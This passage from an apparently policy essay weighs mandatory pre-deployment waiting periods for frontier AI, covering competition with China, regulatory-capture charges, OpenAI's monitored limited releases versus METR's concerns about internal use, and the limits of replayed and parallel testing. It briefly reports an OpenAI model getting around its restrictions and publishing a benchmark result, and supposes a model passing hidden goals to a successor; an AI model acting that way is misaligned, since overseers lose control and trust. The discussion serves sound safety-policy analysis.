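If one company waits while its rivals carry on, the only result may be that the rivals get ahead. When Anthropic suggested a pause earlier in 2026, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown. He said that even leaving China aside, Elon Musk would never agree to one.

A law would bind every American developer equally, including Musk's company, xAI, but it wouldn't bind Chinese developers. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and critics can use the same argument against his waiting period.

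Supporters of slower development have two answers. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue that Chinese companies partly depend on American progress, because they train models on the outputs of American ones and could steal American methods and weights, so slower American progress would leave them less to copy. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that having about nine times as much AI computing power as China is a more important American advantage than a research lead of a few months.

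The first answer works only as long as China is following. The second is more durable, but Parrack considers several ways it could fail. For example, China might pool its computing power when American companies can't, or export controls on chips might break down. If the American advantage were only a few months of research, a 60-day wait that caused a four-month delay could use up most of it, while a 14-day wait would be much less risky.

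If a waiting rule covers only internal use and the developer releases its model on the first day, rivals' researchers could use the model before the developer's own. elifland and romeo therefore distinguish internal-only waits from uniform ones, which also cover outside users. A uniform rule avoids this problem but is harder to enforce, because the developer would have to recognise which customers were doing AI research.

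David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios in *AI leaders beg* (2026). He was accusing Anthropic of wanting rules that suit itself. Mandatory audits and outside testing do favour large companies, which can spread the cost over more customers, and a company that already has safeguards loses little when the law requires them.

The accusation is less convincing for the waiting period, which would most disadvantage the developer with the best unreleased model. But if a law compared each new model with the same developer's previous one, a company catching up with the leaders would have to wait even when its model was weaker than those already on sale. annawang's exemption for less capable models would protect small developers, but perhaps not a serious challenger. Lifland's group wants stricter limits than Amodei does, so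 support for the idea doesn't come only from companies that would benefit.

### Learning from release

OpenAI reached almost the opposite conclusion to METR's about when to test. After a model built for very long tasks got around its restrictions in ways that earlier tests had missed, OpenAI concluded in July 2026 that "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". Test conditions never quite match real use, so OpenAI wants developers to release a model to a limited group, watch it closely, pause when something goes wrong, and turn each failure into a new test before expanding access. It reports that doing better on tests made from real incidents led to safer behaviour afterwards, but gives no figures.

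METR's argument directly challenges this, because it thinks the danger begins with a limited internal release. Pausing doesn't undo what a model has already done. OpenAI couldn't take back the benchmark result its model had published, and the harm would have been much worse if the model had published something dangerous. OpenAI replies that a small, monitored trial limits the damage, and that a company that skips the trial will meet the same failures later with millions of users. That is persuasive for failures that do limited harm each time, but much less so for theft of the weights or a single catastrophic act.

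These positions could be reconciled if monitored trials of real work counted as safety testing during a waiting period. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period restricts only work on future models, so its staff could use a new model for other tasks during that time and report any problems.

Limited release improves evaluation findings because it reveals behaviour that tests miss. How much those findings can influence the release decision depends on who has the model. A company can fairly easily take an experimental model away from 50 of its own researchers, but it would lose revenue and damage its reputation by withdrawing one from paying customers. Announcing in advance when the next group of users will get access also creates another deadline.

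Delaying only the public launch can also do harm, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 essay from the AI Futures Project's notes blog. While outsiders wait, the developer's staff can use the model to build a more powerful successor. The public and other researchers fall further behind what exists inside the company and have less chance to understand it or object. If the model has hidden goals, it may pass them on to the successor before anyone outside has examined it. The essay tentatively recommends delaying public release only if the company also slows its development and internal use. Its main example was Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff had been using for four months while the public still couldn't.

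The strongest reason to delay public release is misuse, since a released model may help someone build a biological weapon. According to the essay, delay probably reduces this risk in the short term, but gradual releases teach society more about each danger and give more defenders the tools to respond, while a long delay followed by a large jump could leave everyone unprepared. The essay also describes biological weapons as a harder case than hacking, because defenders have less of a chance against them.

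The essay would even prefer that companies publicly release models that can nearly automate AI research before using them for that research. Companies might object that they learn whether a model is trustworthy by using it internally. The essay suggests starting internal use with work where mistakes matter less, which would preserve some of OpenAI's method. A public release lets rivals use the model for their own research, which the essay calls plausibly the biggest drawback of its advice.

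Faster automated tests, such as OpenAI's Deployment Simulation, could ease the time limit without delaying any launch. This is a reasonable hope for detecting rare behaviours, because software can produce and check tens of thousands of outputs overnight, more than anyone could read carefully in a few days.

Recreating past incidents is less reliable. When OpenAI put its long-running model back into situations where it had misbehaved, the model didn't always misbehave again, because its behaviour is partly random and OpenAI couldn't rebuild every environment exactly. A model that repeats a particular failure in 30% of replays will pass a single replay 70% of the time but ten in a row only about 3% of the time, so one clean replay shows very little. Automation makes the extra replays easy to run, but it can't supply situations that nobody has met or imagined.

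Running more copies of a test also doesn't make any one of them finish sooner. A developer can run 1,000 half-hour sessions at once and have the results within hours. But if a failure appears only after a model has worked for five days, the test will take about five days however many computers the developer has, so a team with three days will miss it.
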